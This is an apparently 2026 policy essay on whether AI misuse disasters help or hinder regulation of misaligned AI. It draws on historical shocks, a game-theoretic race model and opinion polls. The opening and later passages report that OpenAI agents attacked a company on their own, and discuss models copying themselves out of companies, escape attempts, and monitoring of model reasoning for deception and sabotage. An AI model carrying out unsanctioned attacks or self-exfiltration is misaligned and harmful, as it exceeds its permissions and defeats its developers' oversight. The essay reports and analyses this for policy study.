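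OpenAI's plans after the incident rely more on watching the models. It is extending the software that reads their reasoning to cover training and testing, and is looking for deception, cheating and sabotage as well as security breaches. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Speed matters because, according to The Decoder, the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute.

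Even when an incident is reported quickly, the response may be slow. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and treat each hazard separately. The companies have no agreed response to, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file their plans for such events beforehand. Most of that preparation would be useful whether the event turned out to be misuse or misalignment.

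### How fear of misuse can encourage a race

Fear of misuse could also increase the risk of misalignment by making people build powerful AI faster. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that whoever controls the first very powerful AI will have enormous power over everyone else. If they distrust the heads of rival companies, or a foreign government, but trust themselves, the obvious conclusion is that they should build it first.

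The need for defence is another reason to hurry. There may be a period in which many people can use AI to make a bioweapon or carry out a massive cyberattack, but nobody has an AI good enough to stop them. People who fear this period most will want to build defensive AI as soon as possible. Because jailbreaks are hard to prevent, the safest plan against misuse may be to develop better models quickly in private and release only enough to raise money.

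A company may race with good intentions, but if alignment is difficult, racing is one of the worst things it can do. It has less time to understand what is happening inside its models, and is more likely to patch a fault quickly than to find the cause. It may also test less for deception. Restricting outside access to a model can reduce misuse, but it doesn't reduce the danger the model poses to its own developers. Keeping the most capable models internal also puts them outside rules that take effect only at release.

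It may be hard to persuade such a person to slow down by appealing to their own interests. Suppose going faster raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points for every percentage point of influence over the future that the company gains. Someone convinced that rivals would use that influence badly might accept that tradeoff. The rest of the public, who share the risk without gaining the influence, have much more reason to object.

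A large concession in the argument is that most measures against misuse, apart from the decision to race, are also measures against accidents, in the broad sense that includes misalignment. Audits, licences, closed weights, controls on computing power and resistance to jailbreaks appear on its lists of measures for both risks. That seems right for audits and licences but too generous for resistance to jailbreaks, since a model that no customer can trick may still misbehave by itself. Still, the overlap means that a government can take misuse seriously without encouraging a race, especially if its rules slow every developer down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect less racing to reduce both risks, and formal models of AI races also suggest that competition leads developers to take less care.

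### When a misuse law is a useful base for alignment policy

A misuse law is much more useful for alignment if it puts duties on the developer that begin before release. They could start when a training run passes a certain size, or when the company first gives a model access to tools or important computer systems. Access during tests has to count too. A law that regulates only released models may give a company a reason to keep its best model private, where outsiders are least likely to see it misbehave.

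The law should also describe events by what the system did. An agency that must first prove that a criminal was responsible will have no authority if the model acted on its own. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents already contains suitable wording for cases in which nobody instructed the agent. A legislature could put these cases and criminal misuse under the same reporting duty and let investigators determine the cause later.

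Officials then need enough access to ask questions that lawmakers did not anticipate. To extend the hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order to cover deception, the government's testers would need a wider mandate and more staff, and by then the company might have been using a model internally for months. The testers would also need the underlying records and versions of the models without filters that interfere with their work.

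Some misuse laws offer almost no basis for alignment policy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts no duties on AI developers as such, so extending it to misalignment would mean writing a new law. California's SB 53 would need far less change because it already applies to developers' internal use of their models. The state could define "extensively" in the law's wording on internal use and give officials the test results behind the summaries developers submit.

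## Past disasters that changed policy on a different risk

If a law passed after an AI misuse crisis can later help with misaligned models, other industries should have similar cases, and some do. In the clearest case, a drug safety disaster led Congress to require proof that drugs work.

| Case | What happened | What it showed | What policy followed | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
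| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | A sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States | A drug that seemed safe could harm a fetus, and companies ran trials with little supervision | A US law requiring proof that drugs work, with tighter control of trials | A stalled Senate bill on the drug industry |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down | Operators had poor training and misleading instruments | Stricter US regulation and an industry inspection body | A young regulator and a small inspection programme |
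| Chernobyl, 1986 | A Soviet reactor exploded and contaminated much of Europe | No treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours | Two international conventions within five months | An international agency with guidelines on both subjects |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | A new virus killed millions of people | Countries were badly prepared; the origin is still in dispute | A weak pandemic treaty, and little on risky virus research for years | The World Health Organization and its existing rules |

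### Thalidomide and the proof that drugs work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, could already keep unsafe drugs off the market. Congress gave it that power in 1938, after a company dissolved a useful drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing whether it was poisonous. The law closely matched the disaster that prompted it. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says bills that had been floundering in Congress got serious attention only after people died.

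The 1938 law did not explicitly require a drug to work. The issue came up almost by chance in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry because he thought medicines cost too much. A former drug company executive complained about misleading advertisements, then added that some of the products were useless. Kefauver's 1961 bill proposed giving the FDA more control over drug trials, which would help expose such products. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

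Meanwhile, an American company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, found the safety evidence poor and refused to approve it. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to severe birth defects. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide but only about 17 in the United States. In about seven of the American cases, the family had brought the drug from abroad. The rest had received it through the company's trial, which involved more than 1,000 doctors.

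American newspapers barely covered the disaster at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen the birth defects in Europe, told Congress about them in 1962, but only a couple of press reports followed. In July, while their bill was struggling, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page. The disaster had happened months earlier, and it became a shock in the United States partly because Kefauver needed publicity for his bill.

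Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. The new requirement would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which seemed to work well as a sedative. The existing safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market.

Other parts of the law fitted the disaster better. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency drafted some provisions to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act on its application within 60 days; the new law required the agency to approve the drug first. Companies also had to obtain informed consent from people in trials and report serious side effects.

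Most of Kefauver's provisions for increasing price competition were gone by the time the bill passed, as Mikami (2017) notes in *Orphans in the Market*. The thalidomide disaster had revealed nothing about prices or about whether drugs worked, yet the rule on effectiveness survived, probably because it fitted the remedy for unsafe drugs. The same officials could judge both safety and effectiveness from clinical trials, and in some cases the FDA had already decided that a drug could not be safe unless it worked. Lower prices would have needed different measures, such as the changes to patent law that Kefauver had been considering.

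The law also had drawbacks. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law and 15.7 in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless ones that the law was meant to keep off the market, but critics blamed it for discouraging research and raising prices. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects to its reliance on animal tests. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, so those tests could have missed the harm that had caused the alarm.

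### Three Mile Island and an inspection body worth copying

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor shut down. A valve opened to relieve the pressure but stuck open, while the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that they were losing cooling water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

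About 140,000 people left the area anyway. Officials had contradicted one another. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier, so many Americans already had an idea of what such an event might mean.

The reforms addressed the problems that the accident had revealed in training, control rooms and emergency plans. The commission also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme that dated from 1977. The accident accelerated a change that was already under way. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped policy on other technologies, notes that safety rules were already getting stricter and that many planned plants had been cancelled before the accident.

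The industry also began to inspect itself. In October 1979 a presidential commission urged it to develop its own standards of excellence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. INPO inspects plants and lets its members compare their results, so a company that runs a plant badly loses standing with its peers.

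No treaty followed the accident. Hardly any radiation had escaped, none of it had harmed another country, and American regulators could fix the faults themselves. Foreign governments studied the accident and changed some of their own training and emergency plans. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews, but only to countries that asked for them.

After Chernobyl, plant operators in other countries wanted an organisation like INPO. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow on 15 May 1989 and based many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Both accidents involved reactors, so this is weaker evidence about mismatches than the thalidomide case. It does suggest that a response to one disaster can help with a later, larger problem if it leaves behind an institution that others can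 copy. But this took ten years and a second disaster, and people may not get a second chance with a very capable misaligned AI.

### Chernobyl, two treaties and nuclear weapons

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May to have government experts draft conventions on early notification and on assistance. Countries adopted both that September. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

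The experts built on guidelines the IAEA had written in 1983 and 1984 on which accidents a country should report and how countries could help one another. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to create a forum that both sides in the Cold War would trust. Severity alone would not have been enough to produce a binding agreement. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, countries agreed only on a non-binding plan.

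The conventions were also narrow, covering what governments do after an accident but not how to prevent one. An equivalent for AI might require a government to warn others about an escaped model. That would be useful, but it would do nothing to align the model.

Chernobyl may also have affected policy on a different risk, nuclear war. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was torn between traditional nuclear policy and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons until the explosion "forced his hand". The government had to mobilise troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded officials of the Second World War. Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said the tragedy "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Soviet media also began to debate nuclear dangers seriously for the first time.

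Some of Gorbachev's arguments also seem to draw on the accident. He told former US president Richard Nixon that the weaker side in an arms race could detonate all its weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide and a slow death for its adversary. Europeans who had just measured Soviet fallout in their own countries could easily believe this. Zubok adds that Gorbachev decided immediately after Chernobyl to seek a breakthrough in arms control, and that his government soon accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time.

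But Soviet policy had begun to change much earlier. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) traces the shift to military studies from 1968 and 1972, which found that an army could not advance across a radioactive battlefield as Soviet plans required. In 1985 senior officers secretly drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which was basically ready by that summer. Gorbachev announced it in January 1986, three months before the explosion. The National Security Archive (2016), which published documents the two historians had collected, credits the plan with preparing the way for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

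Chernobyl therefore can't have been the origin of the policy. Gorbachev also had an economic motive. He told colleagues that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was at the limit of its capabilities. Much of the evidence for a change of heart comes from participants' later accounts, and people may prefer to remember a moral awakening than a budget problem. Chernobyl most likely made Gorbachev act sooner and weakened the officials who saw Soviet nuclear power as a heroic achievement. The accident would then still have affected weapons policy, but that effect depended on a leader who already wanted the policy and had a plan.

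### Cows, tankers and a tsunami

Some shocks have changed policy on an issue only weakly connected to them. Mad cow disease spread through British cattle because farmers gave them feed made from other animals, and by 1995 people were catching it. Genetic engineering had nothing to do with the disease, yet AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove modified food, and national bans amounted to an effective moratorium in the European Union.

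Mad cow disease may not be the only cause. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, in the middle of the same period. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it has not studied all its examples closely. If the connection is real, people who no longer trusted officials about one kind of food may have stopped trusting them about another. This would encourage people who hope that any AI shock will make the public more cautious, but public distrust can also produce policy that has little basis in the evidence.

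Germany reacted similarly to Fukushima. An earthquake and tsunami had disabled the Japanese plant, and German reactors faced no comparable tsunami risk, but the government decided to close them all. German opponents of nuclear power had campaigned for decades and could use the accident as an argument against any reactor.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had a much narrower effect. In 1989 the tanker struck a reef and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and Congress responded with a law that gradually required tankers to have double hulls. Concern about climate change also grew at about that time, but AI Impacts judges that this was mostly unrelated to the spill. Double hulls help prevent spills but don't reduce the warming caused by burning the oil, and requiring them gave officials no new power over emissions.

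### COVID-19 and Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considered COVID-19 a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he was telling people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. He was especially concerned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous. He argued that if the world couldn't agree to ban such research after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, it would not agree to restrain AI.

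In 2022 he concluded that the practice run had failed. Governments were not close to banning the research and were still funding it. He thought this should have been a much easier problem than AI. Governments pay for many of the laboratories involved and could stop, and in his view only a handful of researchers wanted the work to continue. AI companies, by contrast, expect enormous profits, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow.

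Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that sensible advisers might gain influence as they became older and more senior. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that even senior advisers made much difference.

Several readers replied that he was drawing too much from one case. Governments are large and inconsistent, and one that fails at an easy task may still manage a harder one. A reader pointed to strong government action after the September 11 attacks, and to the work done before 2000 to stop computers from misreading the new year's date (the Y2K problem). September 11 was a shock, though part of the American response was directed at Iraq. The Y2K work happened without a disaster, but it had a fixed deadline, and the computers' owners would have suffered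 if they had ignored the problem.

A single case can greatly change an estimate of how often governments respond sensibly to large shocks. Suppose they do so either half the time or only one time in twenty, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. After one failure, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to about 66%. If a success follows, that probability falls to about 16%, because a success would be very surprising if governments almost never responded sensibly. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the choice of cases matters so much.

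A defender of Soares would argue that most of the successes don't count, because restraining AI is harder than anything governments have achieved, including their responses to September 11 and Y2K. Advocates would therefore need to make a government perform far better than usual, and COVID-19 was probably the closest available test of whether they can. This is a reasonable argument against relying on governments for everything. It is less relevant to whether a shock could get a government to adopt a modest measure such as testing for deception, the kind of policy the mismatch claim mainly concerns.

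The readers also disagreed about Soares's claim that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's spending plans, which a reader who knew the episode blamed on a lack of grassroots support. Another quickly found reports of smaller sums, about $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and thought even these would be a significant win. Someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had found policy there easy to influence.

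Another objection was that it was too soon to judge. Campaigners in other fields often expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, and Soares was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts could still find no significant policy changes on gain-of-function research. But in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and suspended funding for such research elsewhere until officials had written a new policy.

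The order fell well short of the worldwide ban that Soares had in mind, but it contradicted his main example, a government that kept paying for the research. It came more than five years after the pandemic began, under a president who blamed a Chinese laboratory for the virus. If Soares meant that the pandemic would never change this policy, he was wrong, but he may still be right about AI if five years is too long to wait.

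### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of historical cases, written for people who work on AI governance, asks when a warning shot leads countries to sign an agreement. Its answer is that five things help: an institution that can already bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests point the same way, and a solution that is ready to use. Besides the two nuclear accidents and COVID-19, its main case is the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists discovered in 1985. This is roughly how the conditions apply:

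| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ready solution | Only for domestic use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Agreement | None | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | A treaty in 2025, without the United States |

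The ozone case had the longest preparation. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and industry successfully lobbied against regulation for a decade. By the time the ozone hole appeared, the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a chemical company that had opposed regulation, had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs and now stood to gain from regulation.

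The pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate. It has no direct means of enforcement, and countries did not settle how to share samples of dangerous viruses. Earlier outbreaks had led to less change. SARS resulted in stronger international reporting rules in 2005, but Ebola in 2014 produced mainly calls for better preparation.

Four cases are too few to establish five conditions. Every case in the table had an institution, so comparing them can't show whether an institution makes a difference. The argument that the policy response to Chernobyl needed the IAEA is plausible, but it is inferred from how slowly countries have negotiated other treaties and hasn't been tested. Knowing that a treaty exists also makes it easy to conclude that interests were aligned beforehand. The analysis warns that its conditions overlap and that it offers a rough map, not a predictive model.

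Another weakness is that the paper's cases are well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention. People rarely mention disasters that changed nothing, so the sample probably underrepresents them. The paper also counts only international agreements, so Three Mile Island appears as a failure even though it transformed American nuclear regulation. Thalidomide isn't among the cases, but the same criterion would leave out Congress's response to it, which needed no foreign government's consent.

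### What separates a useful mismatch from a wasted one

The most important condition for a shock to help with a different risk seems to be that one remedy can cover both. Drug trials could test effectiveness as well as safety, but double hulls on oil tankers could do nothing about climate change. In AI, giving officials access to unreleased models would be more like drug trials, because they could test for several risks at once, while a rule on deepfakes would not help with other risks.

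Someone must also have a proposal ready, as Kefauver had his bill and Gorbachev his generals' plan, and be willing to connect it to the disaster. After COVID-19, the people trying to reduce biological risks did not even agree that gain-of-function research was the best target, and Soares accepted that specialists might prefer other targets. A sponsor can still expect to lose the parts of a proposal that seem unrelated to the disaster, as Kefauver lost his provisions on prices.

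Agreement on what caused a disaster matters most when the remedy depends on the cause. People who believe COVID-19 came from an animal have less reason to see it as an argument for restricting laboratories, so the dispute over its origin weakened the case for restrictions. Similarly, if people disagree about whether a hacker or the model was responsible for an AI disaster, a law that applies to only one of them will be hard to pass.

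Harm across borders seems necessary mainly for treaties. Support from people in power matters for any policy, and advocates can do less to prepare it than any other condition. The AI Kill Switch Act had a ready text and a broad remedy, and the cause of the break-in at Hugging Face was known, but the bill stayed in committee while Republican leaders opposed moving quickly. Kefauver's bill had also faced powerful opponents, but it became law less than three months after the Washington Post's story about thalidomide. The difference may be that thalidomide had maimed thousands of children, while the break-in had physically hurt nobody.

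## Whether any large shock helps alignment policy

If the AI Kill Switch Act stalled because the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, a disaster with thousands of victims, even one caused by a terrorist, might revive it. The opposing view rests on this hope, but supporters of the mismatch claim fear that Congress would respond to the terrorist and then consider the problem of AI solved.

### Why a shock of the wrong kind could help

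Many people already fear AI but want politicians to deal with other things first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely and still left AI off the list. Only about 7% of those who thought it likely listed AI, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Persuading more people that the danger is real may therefore do little to make politicians act. A disaster could lead voters to give AI a higher priority even if it didn't change how dangerous they think AI is.

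A government that treats AI as urgent spends money on it and hires people. Officials who test models for bioweapons risks would already have many of the skills needed to test for deception, and a government can retrain an experienced team faster than it can build a new one.

A disaster also weakens the presumption against regulation, because governments find it easier to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. Within the industry, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and enough detail to write rules that might work.

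The institutions that a government builds in response to a shock could also outlast the fear that prompted them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it on demand. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want it mainly because they expect misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction. But they point out that people who doubt this have other reasons to want it, such as preventing terrorism. A government that built an Off Switch after a bioweapon attack could later use it to stop work on a misaligned system.

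*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues the more general point in its title and recommends assuming that claims of one AI risk distracting from another are false. Someone who has learned to fear what hackers can do with AI agents may well be easier to convince that the agents themselves could be dangerous.

### Why it could make things worse

Congress has few working days, so every AI bill competes for hearings and votes. Passing one bill also removes a reason to pass the next. A politician who has voted for a law against AI-designed bioweapons can tell voters that the problem is being dealt with, and colleagues who want a second law have to explain what was wrong with the first.

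Agencies also tend to keep their original aims. An agency set up to prevent AI-assisted terrorism would hire biologists and intelligence officers and justify its budget by the attacks it had stopped. Its legal powers might cover deceptive models, but few of its staff would be looking for them.

A misuse disaster could lead to a policy that works well against misuse but increases the risk of misalignment. Barnett and Scher compare the Off Switch with a US national project, in which the government would race to develop advanced AI and try to control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both plans. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under the Off Switch but high under the national project. Officials who had just seen terrorists use a commercial model could argue for either plan.

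Panic is another danger. One pessimistic alignment researcher has argued that good AI policy requires many separate decisions to be right, and that a disaster reliably changes only how frightened people are. They then have to make those decisions in a hurry, with whatever understanding of AI they already had. If the most careful developers are in the countries most willing to regulate, they might face the strictest rules, which could let a more reckless developer take the lead. AI researchers who resented the rules might turn against safety work. Governments might also conclude that AI is so powerful that they should invest far more in it.

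For a warning shot in 2023, with extremely powerful AI arriving in 2050, the researcher guessed an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of things getting a lot worse and a 3% chance of them getting a lot better. These guesses were admittedly very unreliable. Though pessimistic, the researcher thought a shock unrelated to misalignment could help if it came early enough. The best case was a huge accident involving a less capable AI, decades before anyone could build a dangerous one. Serious technical people could then discuss frightening outcomes more openly, and AI development might slow by about five years.

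Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that shocks build on one another. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, because people will have heard similar stories. As of August 2025, they also thought the world might be in a worse position to restrict dangerous virus research than before COVID-19, because the issue had become more partisan.

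### Why both sides can be right

The two sides disagree partly because one counts the amount of attention misalignment gets and the other counts its share of all attention to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that policymakers give AI 100 units of attention a year and misalignment gets 20% of it. If a misuse disaster triples the total to 300 but halves misalignment's share to 10%, misalignment gets 30 units instead of 20. The increase helps with anything governments can provide in small amounts, such as research grants, briefings or a few more people to test models. Misalignment would get less attention than before only if its share fell below 6.7%.

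But suppose a legislature is going to pass exactly one AI law, and the chance that the law deals with misalignment equals misalignment's share of attention. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, so does the chance, regardless of how much total attention AI risk receives.

This assumes that the legislature would have passed a law anyway. Suppose instead that the disaster raises the chance of any AI law from 10% to 60%:

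| Illustrative quantity | Before the disaster | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention to AI | 100 | 300 |
| Misalignment's share | 20% | 10% |
| Attention to misalignment | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of an alignment law, if one AI law is certain to pass | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of an alignment law, if the disaster makes a law more likely | 2% | 6% |

In the last row, the disaster triples the chance of an alignment law, even though only one law can pass. It also raises the chance of a law that ignores misalignment from 8% to 54%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how long such a law would delay the next one. A delay of two years might not matter much, but ten years could be too long if AI is improving quickly.

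The United States in 2026 was closer to the last row. Congress had passed none of the main bills prompted by the year's AI scares, so there was little alignment legislation for a new disaster to displace. A country about to pass a broad AI law would lose more if a scandal narrowed that law.

### A model of two players racing

A shock might also affect AI developers directly, by making them more afraid of a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that fear alone would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do.

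The model has two players, such as the United States and China. Each must decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- π is the chance that the AGI is aligned.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player if it isn't.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.
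- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a misaligned AGI would harm both players. It therefore cancels out when a player compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in this condition at all.

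For example, suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of alignment is 80%, deploying reduces the leader's payoff by 8, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe and the prize is worth 20. The leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player would rather deploy than let the rival deploy, even though it expects to lose by deploying. If a shock convinces both players that they would each lose 200 in a catastrophe, the expected loss rises to 32 for the leader and 40 for the follower, and leading is still better by 8.

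With these numbers, a player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds 10, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes it wider.

A shock speeds up the race if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Each player then has an extra incentive to lead, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment, so a more frightening catastrophe makes each more eager to build AGI first. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

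This is how several changes would affect the example:

| Change | A player prefers to lead if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth its risks if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 35 |
| The cost of catastrophe doubles | 10 | 60 |
| The chance of alignment falls to 40% | 20 | 170 |
| The player thinks the rival has only a 75% chance of alignment | 3.75 | 35 |
| The player thinks this and the cost of catastrophe doubles | Any value | 60 |
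| The leader must also pay 50 if its AGI is misaligned | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| The follower gets a quarter of the prize | 20 | 46.7 |

The third row matters for the mismatch claim because it shows that the kind of shock can make a difference even in this model. Tan treats a warning shot as something that raises people's estimates of D. But a model that breaks into another company may instead lower their estimates of π, which makes the prize seem less likely and gives both players slightly more reason to wait. A terrorist attack is weaker evidence about whether developers can align their models. It might mainly show how powerful AI has become, which raises V and encourages them to deploy. The kind of shock makes no difference if the prize is so large that it exceeds both thresholds. If the break-in makes only the rival look careless, the saviour premium grows.

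### What would change the race

The last two rows show Tan's proposed remedies. The first is a liability that falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. A developer would have to deposit the money before deployment, because nobody could collect it after human extinction. It would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The liability would have to be twice D to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared about both players. No company or country could pay that for a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still raise the threshold. The full amount might be feasible for disasters that people would survive.

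The second remedy is an agreement to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 42% would have the same effect as the full liability, and an equal split would remove the incentive to race. Inspections could also calm the players by showing that neither is close to AGI. But if inspections showed that one was getting close, the other might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan thinks they need to come with a shared prize.

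A shock can still slow the race in this model if it leads governments to adopt such measures. The result therefore conflicts less with the opposing view than it first appears to, because it is an argument that frightening developers isn't enough, and the opposing view is mostly about governments.

The result also depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately. The comparison leaves out the case where both wait, even though the model assumes that more time for safety research would make AGI safer. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first, so a shock that raised the expected harm could help.

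The cancellation also requires a catastrophe to hurt both players equally and to be equally likely whoever deploys. The race in the model is intense because the follower gets almost nothing. If several companies could make money from AGI, as they do from current AI systems, falling behind would be much less frightening. Real players also have employees, investors and voters who may refuse to go along with a suicidal bet. The model therefore explains well why a frightened developer might keep going, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a real one is to do so.

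### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

If any shock helps, the events of 2026 should have made the public more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a baseline from before Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, after the debut of Mythos. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. That poll came after the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

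| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

There is no sign that concern about the pace of AI rose. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. Excluding unsure respondents, 75% thought AI was moving too fast in February and 65% did in September. The pollsters used different wording and samples, so this doesn't prove that concern fell, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

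Quinnipiac University's polling gives a similar result. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, the figure was 53%. Opinion had turned against AI before the year's biggest shocks and then changed little.

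*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) about future AI systems that could threaten human survival. Asked what worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse was still the more common fear two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked a company by themselves. But the third who were more worried about agents is a large share of the public, and nobody had asked the same question before the break-in.

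Most Americans did not seem to think they had to choose. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

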